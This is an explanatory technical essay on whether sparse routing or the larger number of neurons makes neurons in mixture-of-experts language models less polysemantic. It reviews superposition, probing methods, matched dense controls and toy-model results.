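# Routing or added neurons: what makes sparse expert models less polysemantic

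## Neurons, superposition and mixture-of-experts layers

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next token in a text, where a token is a word or a piece of one. Interpretability researchers try to work out what such a network computes by looking at its parts, and the smallest natural part is the neuron. Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a 70-million-parameter model that fires on the second word of "prime factors", on "International Coven", and on many other unrelated phrases.

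Most of the research on this problem concerns dense models, which use all their parameters on every token. A mixture-of-experts (MoE) model divides some layers into blocks called experts, and a small component called the router selects a few of them for each token, so most of the model's parameters go unused on any given token. Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, report that neurons inside experts are less polysemantic than neurons in dense models, and they name sparse routing as the main reason. But the MoE models also have far more neurons than dense models that use the same compute per token, and extra neurons might have the same effect without a router. The question here is whether the routing or the extra neurons are responsible.

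### Features and neurons

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer keeps one vector for each token position, the residual stream, and every layer reads that vector and adds something to it:

r ← r + Δ_attention + Δ_feed-forward

Attention moves information between positions, while the feed-forward layer works on each position separately. It expands the vector at that position into a longer list of hidden units, called neurons, applies a nonlinear function to them, and projects the result back down. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) explains why the coordinates of the residual stream are not neurons. If all the coordinates are rotated and the weights that read them undo the rotation, the model behaves exactly as before, so no single coordinate has a special meaning. The nonlinear function breaks that symmetry for the hidden units because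 it acts on each one separately. This makes features more likely to line up with neurons but doesn't guarantee that they will.

A feature is a property of the input that the model represents, such as "this token is inside a LaTeX superscript". Researchers have not agreed on a definition. Gurnee and colleagues mean a property that most people would recognise. Elhage and colleagues prefer to define it as a property that a large enough network would reliably give its own neuron, which assumes that size helps. Both groups treat a feature as a direction in activation space, and the activations move along that direction when the feature is present.

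Polysemanticity is easy to confuse with superposition, but it can occur without it. Suppose a layer has two neurons, and feature A moves their activations along (1, 1) while feature B moves them along (1, −1). These directions are orthogonal, so a later layer can recover both features without error, taking half the sum of the two activations as the strength of A and half the difference as the strength of B. There is no superposition, because the layer represents two features in two dimensions without interference. Both neurons are still polysemantic, because each responds to both features.

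Superposition means representing more features than there are dimensions, so some feature directions can't be orthogonal. For example, three features can share two neurons with their directions 120 degrees apart. When only the first is active, at strength 1, reading along either of the other directions gives −0.5 instead of 0. A nonlinearity that sets negative values to zero removes that error. But when two features are active together, the reading for each is 0.5 instead of 1, which the nonlinearity can't correct. The arrangement therefore works well only if the features seldom occur together. Elhage and colleagues observed this trade-off in small networks trained on synthetic data. With two dimensions and five features, the networks represented only the two most important features when features were common, and all five, arranged as a pentagon, when features were rare.

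If a layer responds to more features than it has neurons, some neurons must respond to more than one feature, so superposition in a layer implies polysemanticity. But polysemanticity can also occur without superposition, as the two-neuron layer shows. The essay *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* lists that case and two others: nonlinear representations of features, and compositional representations that don't use features. The difference matters for MoE models because the usual measurements are of neurons. If the neurons are less polysemantic, the layer may have less superposition, or the same features may only line up better with the neurons.

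### From a dense layer to an MoE layer

Most recent models use a gated feed-forward layer called SwiGLU, which *GLU Variants Improve Transformer* (2020) proposed and which *Prox* (2026) still calls the most widely adopted gated variant, with Qwen3, Llama 3 and Mistral as examples. It has three weight matrices where older layers had two:

h = Swish(W_gate x) ⊙ (W_up x)

FFN(x) = W_down h

Here x is the layer's input vector, ⊙ is entrywise multiplication, and Swish(z) = z·σ(z), where σ is the logistic function. Swish(z) is near zero when z is very negative and near z when z is large and positive. The entries of h are the neurons. Each is a product of two numbers and can be strongly negative or strongly positive, so a neuron can respond in either direction, as the second neuron above does to feature B.

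An MoE layer replaces this one block with E smaller blocks of the same form, the experts E₁, E₂ and so on. Shazeer, Mirhoseini and colleagues (2017), in *Outrageously Large Neural Networks*, introduced the sparse version, in a recurrent network that predates the transformer, and its output equation has hardly changed since:

y = Σᵢ gᵢ Eᵢ(x)

The weights gᵢ come from the router, usually a single matrix. The router multiplies x by that matrix to get one score per expert, turns the scores into probabilities with a softmax, and keeps the k largest. The other experts get gᵢ = 0 and are not computed. Suppose four experts score 2, 1, 0 and −1, and k = 2. The softmax gives 0.64, 0.24, 0.09 and 0.03, and the layer outputs 0.64 E₁(x) + 0.24 E₂(x). *OLMoE* (Muennighoff, Soldaini and colleagues, 2024) and *RouterInterp* (2026) use this form. Shazeer and colleagues, like the models in *When Are Experts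 Misrouted?* (2026), select the k largest scores first and apply the softmax only to those. The weights in this example are then 0.73 and 0.27, which add up to one.

Left to itself, a router tends to send everything to the same few experts. Shazeer and colleagues describe the loop: favoured experts train faster, which makes the router favour them more. Muennighoff and colleagues trained a model without any countermeasure and watched the first layer assign all tokens to one expert. Later a second expert began to receive some, while the rest remained dead weight. The standard remedy is an extra term in the training loss,

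L_balance = E · Σᵢ fᵢ Pᵢ

where fᵢ is the fraction of tokens that go to expert i and Pᵢ is the average probability that the router gives it. With one expert per token, the term equals 1 when the load is even and approaches E when a single expert takes everything. *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* (2026) gives the same formula. Balancing has a bearing on polysemanticity, because an unused expert adds neurons only on paper. It also pushes the other way: Muennighoff and colleagues suspect that forcing roughly equal use may keep experts from specialising.

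An MoE model therefore has both total parameters, which are all those it stores, and active parameters, which are those it uses on one token. In a dense model, the two counts are equal. The active fraction, k/E, is the share of experts that run on each token, and a smaller fraction means sparser routing. The figures below come from Muennighoff and colleagues for OLMoE and from *When Are Experts Misrouted?* for the other two models.

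| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Experts per layer | Experts run per token | Active fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 6.9 billion | 1.3 billion | 64 | 8 | 0.125 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 21 billion | 3.6 billion | 32 | 4 | 0.125 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 30.5 billion | 3.3 billion | 128 | 8 | 0.0625 |

The active share of the parameters is larger than the active share of the experts (19% against 12.5% in OLMoE) because attention and the embeddings run on every token.

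### Probing with a few neurons

The evidence on real MoE models rests largely on k-sparse probing, which Gurnee and colleagues developed on dense models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. The k in the name counts neurons and has nothing to do with the number of experts. Take the LaTeX superscript again. The researcher collects tokens that lie inside a superscript and tokens that do not, runs the model on all of them, and records the activation of every neuron in a layer. For neuron j, the ranking score is the gap between its two average activations:

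aⱼ = | mean of hⱼ on positive examples − mean of hⱼ on negative examples |

The k neurons with the largest gaps stay and the rest drop out. A logistic regression then learns to predict the label from those k activations alone. (Ranking by the gap is a shortcut. Finding the best possible set of k neurons is a hard combinatorial problem, and Gurnee and colleagues also used slower methods that solve it exactly for small k.)

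The last step is to score the classifier on examples that it has not seen. Precision is the share of its positive verdicts that are right, recall is the share of true positives that it catches, and F1 combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The researcher repeats this for k = 1, 2, 4 and so on, and looks at how the score grows. If a layer spreads a feature over dozens of neurons, a probe with one neuron should do badly, and the score should rise as neurons are added. If one neuron already gives a score near the maximum, that neuron seems to be dedicated to the feature. Herbst and colleagues therefore take success at k = 1 as a sign of a monosemantic neuron, one that responds to a single feature.

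A high F1 score from a one-neuron probe is a reasonable sign that the neuron is monosemantic, but the probe only tests whether the neuron separates the positive examples from the negative examples in the dataset. Suppose features A and B never occur together. The second neuron in the two-neuron layer then outputs 1 when A is present, −1 when B is present and 0 otherwise. A one-neuron probe for A and a one-neuron probe for B both select this neuron, and both score a perfect F1. By the usual reading, the layer has a monosemantic neuron for each feature, but the same neuron responds to both.

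Gurnee and colleagues probed for 21 compound words, such as "prime factors". Their negative examples were all phrases that contained only one of the two words, and they found many individual neurons that separated the two classes almost perfectly. On a much wider body of text, the same neurons also fired on many unrelated phrases that the negative examples had not included.

Rare features make the gap wider. If a feature is present on one token in a thousand, and a neuron fires on 95% of those tokens and 1% of all others, the neuron's F1 is 0.97 on a test set with equal numbers of positives and negatives. In ordinary text, however, over 90% of its firings are on tokens without the feature. Gurnee and colleagues found a milder real case, a neuron with an F1 above 0.95 for the titles of arXiv papers. Titles accounted for less than half of its activations, and the rest were section headings.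 The neuron may be monosemantic for a broader feature than the one they had in mind. They do not claim to have proved monosemanticity even for their best candidates, such as a neuron that is active almost only on French text, because no sample of text can rule out a rare second feature.

A low score at k = 1 is also ambiguous. A model might represent "living female soccer player" with three monosemantic neurons, one for each part. Even without superposition, a single neuron would then predict the feature badly, though all three together would predict it well.

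### The confound

Even with a perfect probe, comparing an MoE model with a dense one would not show what caused any difference between them. Researchers usually match the dense model to the MoE's active parameters, so that both need about the same compute to run. Herbst and colleagues did this for all their pairs except one, which they added to control for total size.

Muennighoff and colleagues trained a dense model and an MoE with 1.3 billion active parameters each. The dense model has 8,192 neurons in each feed-forward layer. Each MoE layer has 64 experts of 1,024 neurons and runs 8 of them per token, so 8,192 neurons are active there too. Matching active parameters is right for comparing training efficiency, which was their aim. But the MoE layer stores 65,536 neurons, eight times as many as the dense layer, and each token passes through only an eighth of them. The MoE therefore differs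 from the dense model both in having more neurons and in selecting which of them process each token.

Adding neurons and routing tokens could each make neurons less polysemantic. Fewer features have to share a neuron when there are eight times as many neurons, and routing limits each expert's neurons to the tokens the router sends them. Elhage and colleagues predicted less superposition in MoE models before anyone had probed one at scale. Their argument involves both changes, since the model gets several times more neurons for a similar amount of computation only if a fraction of them run.

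Write P for the polysemanticity of a layer on some fixed measure. The difference between the two layers splits into two parts if one imagines a third, a dense layer with 65,536 neurons that all run on every token:

P(MoE, 65,536) − P(dense, 8,192) = [P(dense, 65,536) − P(dense, 8,192)] + [P(MoE, 65,536) − P(dense, 65,536)]

The first bracket is the capacity effect, the change from adding neurons while all of them stay active. The second is the routing effect, the change from running only selected experts while the total number of neurons stays fixed. A comparison at equal active size measures only the left-hand side, which is the sum of the two effects. If polysemanticity falls by 0.2 in that comparison, the router may have caused all of the fall or none of it. The extra neurons may even have lowered polysemanticity by 0.3 while the router raised it by 0.1.

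## What can be held equal: parameters, neurons and compute

To separate the capacity effect from the routing effect, a researcher needs dense models that match the MoE in some respects and differ from it in others. They can be matched on the number of parameters, the number of neurons or the compute per token. These three rise together when a model grows without changing shape. But an MoE has a different shape, so a dense model that matches it on one can differ greatly on the others.

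### What a neuron costs

Let d be the width of the residual stream (its number of coordinates). A neuron in a SwiGLU layer has one row of W_gate, one row of W_up and one column of W_down, each with d entries, so it costs 3d parameters. (In older layers without the gate it costs 2d.) An expert with h neurons costs 3dh. A layer that has E experts and runs k of them therefore has these counts:

stored: Eh neurons, 3dEh parameters

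run on each token: kh neurons, 3dkh parameters

The router adds dE parameters, which is 1/(3h) of the number in the experts. With 1,024 neurons per expert, that is about 0.03%, small enough to ignore. It is too large to ignore when the experts are tiny, as in the models of *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts*, where each expert is a single neuron and a standard router would take up 10% of all parameters.

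Some MoE layers also have a shared expert, a feed-forward network that every token uses alongside the experts the router selects (*Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training*, 2026). The shared expert adds the same number of neurons to both counts. The size of attention and the embeddings also depends on d, which matters when someone widens a dense model to match an MoE.

Compute follows active parameters closely. *Mixture-of-Experts Can Surpass Dense LLMs Under Strictly Equal Resource* (Li, Lo and colleagues, 2026) estimates that each token takes about two arithmetic operations per active parameter, excluding embeddings, plus 4dSL operations for attention in a model with width d, L layers and a sequence of S tokens. Two models with equal active counts therefore need roughly the same compute per token, though the attention term can differ if one is wider or deeper.

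### Routing as a mask on a wide layer

The neurons of an MoE layer are the neurons of one wide dense layer, and the router only decides which of them take part. To see this, recall that each expert is a small SwiGLU layer, and write u⁽ⁱ⁾ for the activations of the neurons in expert i, so that

Eᵢ(x) = W_down⁽ⁱ⁾ u⁽ⁱ⁾

If all E experts run and every gate weight gᵢ equals 1, the layer outputs the sum of the Eᵢ(x). We can stack the experts' gate matrices into one matrix with Eh rows, do the same with the up matrices, and place the down matrices side by side. Swish and the entrywise product act on each neuron separately, so the stacked matrices produce the same activations as the separate experts, joined into one vector u. Multiplying u by the wide down matrix gives the same sum, so the experts together are a dense layer with Eh neurons.

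With the router back in place, the output is

y = W_down (m(x) ⊙ u(x))

where the mask m(x) repeats each gate weight gᵢ h times. Take the earlier example of four experts, in which the router gave weights of 0.64 and 0.24 to two experts and 0 to the others. If each expert has two neurons, the mask is (0.64, 0.64, 0.24, 0.24, 0, 0, 0, 0). It sets whole blocks of neurons to zero and rescales the rest.

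*Approximating Two-Layer Feedforward Networks for Efficient Transformers* (Csordás, Irie and Schmidhuber, 2023) treats an MoE layer as an approximation to a wide feedforward layer of the older kind, without a gate. The paper compares the MoE with a mask over individual neurons, which keeps the K largest activations and sets the others to zero. The mask saves less than half of the computation, because the layer has to compute all the activations before it can rank them. A router avoids computing them all by choosing blocks of neurons in advance, but it has to choose without their activations.

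Here, an "active" neuron is one that is computed, even if its activation is zero. In a 47-million-parameter dense model with 2,053 neurons per layer, Csordás and colleagues found that fewer than 200 had non-zero activations on an average token. That model's nonlinearity sets negative values to exactly zero, which Swish does not. So a wide dense layer that computes all its neurons may still have few non-zero activations on a given token.

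The condition that every gate weight equals 1 also matters, because a softmax router that runs all E experts still scales each block by a weight that varies with the input, and these weights sum to 1. *Sparsity Saves Compute, Not Samples* (Ghosh, Nguyen and Rinaldo, 2026) calls a model with such a router a dense mixture and treats top-k routing as a special case. A comparison with an MoE needs a dense layer with no router.

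The wide dense layer has to be trained from the start. Switching off the mask in a finished MoE does not produce the same layer, because the MoE's neurons were trained with the mask on and its later layers have never received the sum of all the experts. The equivalence concerns what the two layers can compute, and training may lead them to quite different weights.

### Why one dense model is not enough

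A dense model's active and total parameter counts are equal, so it can't match both counts of an MoE in which k is smaller than E. The same holds for neurons.

Let Q(total neurons, active neurons) be the polysemanticity score of a layer, with residual width, depth and training held fixed. The MoE scores Q(Eh, kh), and a dense model with the same number of active neurons scores Q(kh, kh). In this notation, the split from the previous section becomes

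Q(kh, kh) − Q(Eh, kh) = [Q(kh, kh) − Q(Eh, Eh)] + [Q(Eh, Eh) − Q(Eh, kh)]

The capacity effect still comes first and the routing effect second, but each subtraction is now reversed, so a positive number means less polysemanticity. Both brackets contain Q(Eh, Eh), the score of the wide dense control. Estimating them requires two dense models with the MoE's residual width, a narrow one with kh neurons and a wide one with Eh. Ignoring the router's weights, the narrow model's parameter count equals the MoE's active count, and the wide model's equals the MoE's total count.

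The same problem can arise when comparing MoE models with one another. Adding experts while keeping k fixed raises the total number of neurons and lowers the active fraction.

*Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* happens to contain all three terms of the split, though for perplexity and not for polysemanticity. Perplexity is the exponential of the average prediction loss, and lower is better. The models have a residual width of 1,024 and trained on WikiText-103, a corpus of Wikipedia articles. The MoE has 1,024 one-neuron experts in each layer and runs 12 of them, reaching a perplexity of 33.93. A dense model with 12 neurons per layer reaches 34.49, and one with 1,120 reaches 29.36. (The 96 neurons beyond 1,024 make up for the router's parameters.) With perplexity in place of Q, the split is

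34.49 − 33.93 = (34.49 − 29.36) + (29.36 − 33.93)

0.56 = 5.13 − 4.57

The extra neurons improved perplexity by 5.13, but running only 12 of them on each token took away most of that improvement, so the left-hand side alone makes it look as if turning the dense layer into an MoE changed very little. Even the 0.56 favors the MoE, because it comes from the best of three training runs. The other two ended at 34.35 and 34.37. Ternovtsii and Bilak, who ran the experiments, point out that a layer with 12 active neurons is also far narrower than anything in practical use. A change in polysemanticity need not split between these two effects in the same way.

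### Equal totals with unequal neurons

A dense model can reach a given parameter total in many shapes, so matching total parameters is not enough to obtain the wide dense control. In *Dense vs Sparse Pretraining at Tiny Scale*, Wael (2026) trained an MoE and two dense models, one matching the MoE's active parameters and the other its total parameters. All three have four layers and were trained on TinyStories, a corpus of simple stories for experiments with very small models. The MoE has four experts per layer and runs two of them at a time. The losses below are averages over three runs, measured on stories outside the training set.

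| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Residual width | Neurons per layer | Neurons run per token | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active-matched dense | 14.89 million | 14.89 million | 320 | 1,120 | 1,120 | 1.6545 |
| MoE | 21.06 million | 14.77 million | 256 | 4,096 | 2,048 | 1.5788 |
| Total-matched dense | 21.06 million | 21.06 million | 384 | 1,728 | 1,728 | 1.5608 |

The MoE beats the active-matched model by 0.0758 but loses to the total-matched one by 0.0180, and the ranking is the same in all three runs. Wael did not measure polysemanticity, but the neuron counts show what would go wrong if someone measured it in these three models.

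The MoE and the total-matched dense model store the same number of parameters, but the MoE has more than twice as many neurons because its residual width is 256 instead of 384. The dense model's greater width adds 3.84 million parameters for embeddings and 0.79 million for attention and other shared parts. This leaves 7.96 million for its feed-forward layers, compared with 12.58 million in the MoE. Each of its neurons also uses more parameters, 3 × 384 = 1,152 instead of 768. The dense model therefore has 1,728 neurons per layer, whereas the same feed-forward parameters would make 2,592 per layer at the MoE's neuron size.

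If the MoE's neurons were less polysemantic than those of the total-matched model, the larger number of neurons could still explain the difference. The wider residual stream might also matter, since each neuron reads from it. The active-matched model has a similar defect, because it matches the MoE's active parameters but has only 1,120 neurons, while the MoE runs 2,048. Separating the effect of routing from that of added neurons would require two controls of width 256, one with 2,048 neurons and one with 4,096, all of them running. The 4,096-neuron control would store 21.06 million parameters, the same as the total-matched model that Wael trained.

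The mismatch tends to grow with the number of experts. Suppose each expert's neuron count is a fixed multiple of the residual width, and the dense layer uses the same multiple. Feed-forward parameters then grow with the square of the width. An MoE with E experts must therefore be narrower than a dense model by a factor of √E to have the same total, a relation that *Mixture of Parrots* (Jelassi, Mohri and colleagues, 2024) uses in one of its proofs. Each expert then has 1/√E as many neurons as the dense layer, so the E experts together have √E times as many. That is twice as many with four experts, close to Wael's ratio of 2.4, and eight times as many with 64.

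Csordás and colleagues did train a wide dense control, again to compare perplexity. Their MoE has a residual width of 412 and 128 experts of 128 neurons each, or 16,384 neurons per layer, of which it runs 512. It reached a perplexity of 10.37, well behind the 9.46 of a dense model of roughly similar size (262 million parameters against the MoE's 238 million). But that dense model had a residual width of 1,024 and only 4,110 neurons per layer, so they trained another with a width of 412 and 16,480 neurons per layer, which reached 10.03. The MoE therefore trails the dense model of similar shape by only 0.34, compared with 0.91 for the first one. The remaining 0.57 is the gap between the two dense models, which differ in shape and somewhat in size.

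Even this 0.34 is specific to an MoE that runs about 3% of its experts. When Csordás and colleagues ran four of 16 experts, the MoE reached a perplexity of 11.71, compared with 11.81 for a dense model with the same width and almost the same number of neurons. At least for perplexity, the effect of routing depends on the fraction of experts that are active, so a result from one MoE can't be generalized to all of them.

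### Equal training resources

An MoE and a dense model with the same total parameters generally can't match in both training tokens and training compute. Wael trained all three models on the same tokens, so the dense model matched on total parameters used more compute. Li and colleagues fixed total parameters and training compute, which lets an MoE train on more tokens than a dense model.

Their best MoE at the 7-billion-parameter scale runs about 20% of its parameters on each token. It was trained on 316 billion tokens and reached 0.4543 bits per character, a loss measure where lower is better. A dense model trained with the same compute saw 68 billion tokens and reached 0.4736. To equalise the data as well, the researchers trained the MoE on only 68 billion distinct tokens, repeated between four and five times, and it still reached 0.4590.

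This seems to contradict Wael, whose dense model won at equal total size, but the two studies agree once the tokens are equal. When Li and colleagues trained both kinds of model on 130 billion tokens, the MoE that runs 20% of its parameters scored 0.4703 and the dense model 0.4594. The dense model wins at equal data and the MoE at equal compute. (The models differ greatly in scale, so the agreement is only about the direction.)

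Models with "strictly equal" resources can still have different numbers of neurons. The 7-billion-parameter MoE has 43,008 neurons in each MoE layer and a residual width of 2,048, while the dense model has 11,008 per layer and a width of 4,096. Over all layers, the MoE has about 995,000 neurons and the dense model about 352,000. Li and colleagues wanted to know which architecture makes better use of the same resources, so each model should have the shape that suits it best. In a comparison of polysemanticity, the difference in shape is a confound, and so is the difference in training text if the compute is equal.

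Memorisation experiments suggest that neurons add capacity even if they are inactive on most tokens, so a dense model matched only on active parameters is not a fair comparison. Jelassi and colleagues trained dense models and MoEs on invented phone books, with five-letter names and eight-digit numbers, and recorded the largest book that each model could recall with more than 90% accuracy. The MoEs did as well as dense models with the same total parameters, even when they ran only 2 of 64 experts. One MoE with 42 million active parameters outperformed a dense model with ten times as many.

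Reasoning tasks gave a different result. When the models had to find shortest paths in graphs with 50 nodes, extra experts helped little, and accuracy rose with the number of active parameters. Jelassi and colleagues saw the same contrast in models they trained on ordinary text. At equal total size, MoEs matched dense models on questions of world knowledge but trailed them on commonsense and mathematics.

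Ghosh and colleagues prove a related result. They bound the error of a mixture fitted to n examples, and the leading term is the number of stored parameters divided by n. The bound depends on every expert even though only k run on each input, because different inputs use different experts and the data have to determine all of them. For stored knowledge, then, an MoE behaves like a model of its total size, and a dense model that matches only its active parameters can store much less. Neither result predicts what will happen to polysemanticity, because storing a phone number is different from giving a feature its own neuron.

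## How extra neurons alone change polysemanticity

Adding neurons should reduce polysemanticity if the wider layer represents the same features as the narrow one, because those features then have less need to share neurons. But the wider layer may also learn features that the narrow one ignored. These need neurons too, so the sharing may continue as before.

### Dividing neurons among features

Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, measure how much of a layer each feature takes up. If feature i moves the inputs of the neurons along the vector wᵢ, its capacity is

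Cᵢ = |wᵢ|⁴ / Σⱼ (wᵢ · wⱼ)²

where the sum runs over all features, including i itself. A feature has a capacity of 1 if its direction is orthogonal to all the others, and 0 if the layer ignores it. The capacities of all the features add up to at most the number of neurons. In the earlier example of three features at 120 degrees, each has a capacity of 1/(1 + ¼ + ¼) = 2/3, and the total is 2, the number of neurons.

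Training divides this limited total among the features. Where the loss is lowest for that total, a little more capacity would reduce the loss by the same amount for every feature that shares dimensions. A feature gets a full dimension if it is important enough that extra capacity would keep reducing the loss at that rate or faster until its capacity reached 1. It gets none if even the first bit of capacity would reduce the loss more slowly.

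Scherlis and colleagues solve this exactly for a toy network that has to compute a weighted sum of squares, Σ vᵢxᵢ², with fewer neurons than features. The solution is

Cᵢ = [(κ − 1)vᵢ/λ − 2] / (κ − 3), cut off at 0 and 1

Here vᵢ is the importance of feature i, and κ is the kurtosis of the features, which is higher when they are rarer. The threshold λ takes whatever value makes the capacities add up to the number of neurons, so it falls as neurons are added. For κ above 3, features with importance above λ get a full dimension each, those below 2λ/(κ − 1) get none, and those in between share dimensions.

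Extra neurons therefore do two things at once. They give a full dimension to some features that used to share, and they let in some features that the layer used to ignore. Suppose the i-th most important feature has importance 1/i, and κ = 9, as for a feature that is present on one input in nine and takes two opposite values. The rule then gives these approximate numbers:

| Features in the data | Neurons | Features with a full dimension | Features that share | Features ignored |
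|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 1,850 | 1,000 | 3,000 | 0 |
| 4,000 | 3,700 | 2,730 | 1,270 | 0 |
| 8,000 | 1,850 | 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,000 |
| 8,000 | 3,700 | 2,000 | 6,000 | 0 |

With 4,000 features in the data, doubling the neurons cuts the share of represented features that overlap from 75% to 32%. With 8,000, the share stays at 75% because the wider layer also represents 4,000 new features. Each feature still gets at least as much capacity as before, and the 3,000th feature's capacity, for example, rises from 0.11 to 0.56. So a wider layer can represent any given set of features better without reducing the overall share that overlap.

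Real features appear in far fewer than one input in nine, and the rarer features are, the wider the range of importance in which they share dimensions. If each appears in about one input in a thousand, κ is about 1,000 and the lower threshold is λ/500. With the same 1/i importances and enough features in the data, about 500 features share dimensions for each one that has a full dimension.

Capacity measures superposition, though, and does not show whether features line up with neurons. In the earlier two-neuron layer, both features have a capacity of 1, yet both neurons are polysemantic. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, therefore defines superposition by the feature directions. Enough neurons can remove the need for features to share dimensions, but something else in the network or its training has to align the features with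 the neurons.

### Toy models with more neurons

In *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models*, Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger (2022) varied the number of neurons while keeping the features and the input width fixed. Their experiment is a small version of the comparison between the narrow and the wide dense model. They generated 512 artificial features, each present on one input in 64, so about eight were present at a time. A fixed random matrix compressed the features into 64 numbers, from which a network with one layer of neurons had to recover all 512 values.

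Because the researchers knew the features, they did not need a probe. They switched on one feature at a time and recorded each neuron's activations. A neuron's score was its largest activation divided by the sum of its activations over all features:

r = largest activation / sum of activations

A neuron that responds equally to four features scores 0.25. They called a neuron monosemantic if r exceeded 0.999.

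The number of monosemantic neurons rose with layer width, but the fraction peaked at 512 neurons, one per feature, and then fell. Jermyn and colleagues suspect that longer training would have raised the fraction in the widest networks. In one network with 1,024 neurons, 503 features had one monosemantic neuron each and five had two, while the remaining four had neurons that scored between 0.9 and 0.999. Nearly every feature had its own neuron, but only half of the neurons were monosemantic. Whether width helps beyond 512 neurons therefore depends on whether one averages over features or over neurons.

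Learning rate and initial biases also affected polysemanticity. With 1,024 neurons and a low learning rate, the networks reached the same loss with many more polysemantic neurons. Starting the neurons with negative biases, so that weak inputs do not activate them, made the networks highly monosemantic at every learning rate tested. Extra neurons make a monosemantic solution possible, but training may still produce a polysemantic one that predicts just as well. If a narrow and a wide model are trained with different settings, the settings could cause a difference that looks like an effect of capacity.

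The input width also limits how much extra neurons can help. When the researchers made features more common, until an average input contained about twice as many features as its 64 numbers, almost no monosemantic neurons were left, even though the networks had 1,024 neurons for 512 features. The residual stream is no wider in the wide dense control, so if it is already too crowded, the extra neurons may help very little.

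### Features that share a neuron by chance

Features can also share a neuron when the network has enough neurons to give each feature its own. Lecomte et al., in *What Causes Polysemanticity?*, call this incidental polysemanticity and trace it to the random initial weights. By chance, one neuron may start out responding slightly more than any other to two unrelated features, and training strengthens both responses. If training also favors representing each feature with few neurons, for example through a penalty on activations, that neuron can end up representing both.

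A simple chance model shows how this depends on width. If each of n features settles on one of m neurons at random, two given features settle on the same one with probability 1/m. There are n(n − 1)/2 pairs of features, so the expected number of colliding pairs is

n(n − 1) / 2m

With 1,000 features there are 499,500 pairs, so there are about 244 collisions at 2,048 neurons and 122 at 4,096. With n features and m neurons, the chance that a given feature shares its neuron with at least one other is 1 − (1 − 1/m)ⁿ⁻¹. Doubling the neurons from 2,048 to 4,096 lowers this chance from 39% to 22%.

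In the toy network, a collision lasts only if the two features push the shared neuron in opposite directions. If they push in the same direction, each causes a false reading of the other, and training drives one of them off the neuron. If they push in opposite directions, the false reading is negative and the output's nonlinearity sets it to zero, so nothing separates them. That should leave about half of the collisions, or n²/4m polysemantic neurons. Simulations with 256 features and between 256 and 4,096 neurons closely matched this estimate.

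The simulations presented one feature at a time. If two features sometimes occur together and push a shared neuron in opposite directions, they partly cancel, and training then has a reason to separate them. Unrelated features in text seldom coincide, so the pressure to separate them may be weak, but the factor of one half probably doesn't carry over to a language model. The dependence on 1/m is more general, since it comes from the random start. (Routing changes the calculation, because features can only collide inside an expert that handles both.)

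In this best case for width, doubling the neurons halves the expected number of collisions at any width. This assumes that the number of features, n, stays fixed. If a layer with 4,096 neurons learns 2,000 features instead of 1,000, the expected number of collisions is 488, twice as many as in the narrow layer, and each feature again has a 39% chance of sharing. To keep the number of collisions at 244, the wider layer could learn at most about 1,414 features.

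### Whether larger models represent more features

There is good reason to think that n grows with model size, because a larger model predicts text better and so must pick up regularities that a smaller one misses, many of them rare. Early layers of language models respond to specific sequences of words, and there are far more such sequences than neurons. Gurnee and colleagues estimated from the weights and biases of their models that the first quarter of the feed-forward layers use much more superposition than the rest. In the middle layers, they found neurons that seem to be dedicated to broader properties of the context, such as whether the text is Python code. Extra neurons in early layers may therefore quickly become shared too, while extra neurons in the middle layers may reduce sharing more.

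The same 2023 study provides the most direct evidence on how polysemanticity changes with size in language models. Gurnee and colleagues probed for more than 100 features in seven Pythia models, a family of dense models trained on the same text. On average, the larger models represented a feature with fewer neurons. But some features acquired a dedicated neuron only in the larger models, others split into several finer features, and many stayed the same or changed without any pattern. Splitting would be expected if a larger model uses some of its extra capacity to draw finer distinctions, which adds features to the layer.

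Larger Pythia models are also deeper and have wider residual streams, so the average trend doesn't isolate the effect of capacity. But the trend is in the expected direction, at least for features that a researcher named in advance.

In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) tested whether larger networks have clearer units because they can dedicate more of them to single features. They compared nine networks, from GoogLeNet with 6.8 million parameters to ConvNeXt-B with 89 million. For each unit, participants saw nine images that activated it strongly and nine that activated it weakly, then chose which of two new images activated it more. More than 1,900 people gave over 130,000 answers about 767 units.

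Participants shown natural images as examples were right about 80% of the time for all nine networks, compared with 50% for guessing. GoogLeNet, the oldest network, was at least as easy to interpret as any other, and the newest designs did slightly worse. The nine included ResNet-50 and a wider version, WideResNet-50, and the extra width made little difference.

A unit can pass the main test and still be polysemantic, because the test used the images that activate the unit most and least. If a unit responds strongly to dogs and weakly to cars, the most activating images may all show dogs, and participants will answer correctly without learning that the unit also responds to cars. The null result is still evidence against a large improvement in the average unit, though like the Pythia study, it concerns networks that are small and old by current standards.

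The two results are compatible because Zimmermann and colleagues drew units at random, while Gurnee and colleagues started from a list of features and looked for the neurons that represent them best. The table above shows a similar mixed outcome when the number of neurons doubles and there are 8,000 features. Every feature on a fixed list gets at least as much capacity as before, but the share of features that overlap doesn't change. Vision networks and language models may also differ for other reasons.

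More recent work on larger language models suggests that features continue to share dimensions at every size. In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) examined four families of open models with up to about 70 billion parameters. They treated each token in the vocabulary as a feature and took its direction from the matrix that turns the final residual stream into predictions. A residual stream with a few thousand dimensions has to hold more than 50,000 such directions. The directions overlapped in all four families, with an average squared overlap roughly proportional to 1/m, where m is here the width of the residual stream.

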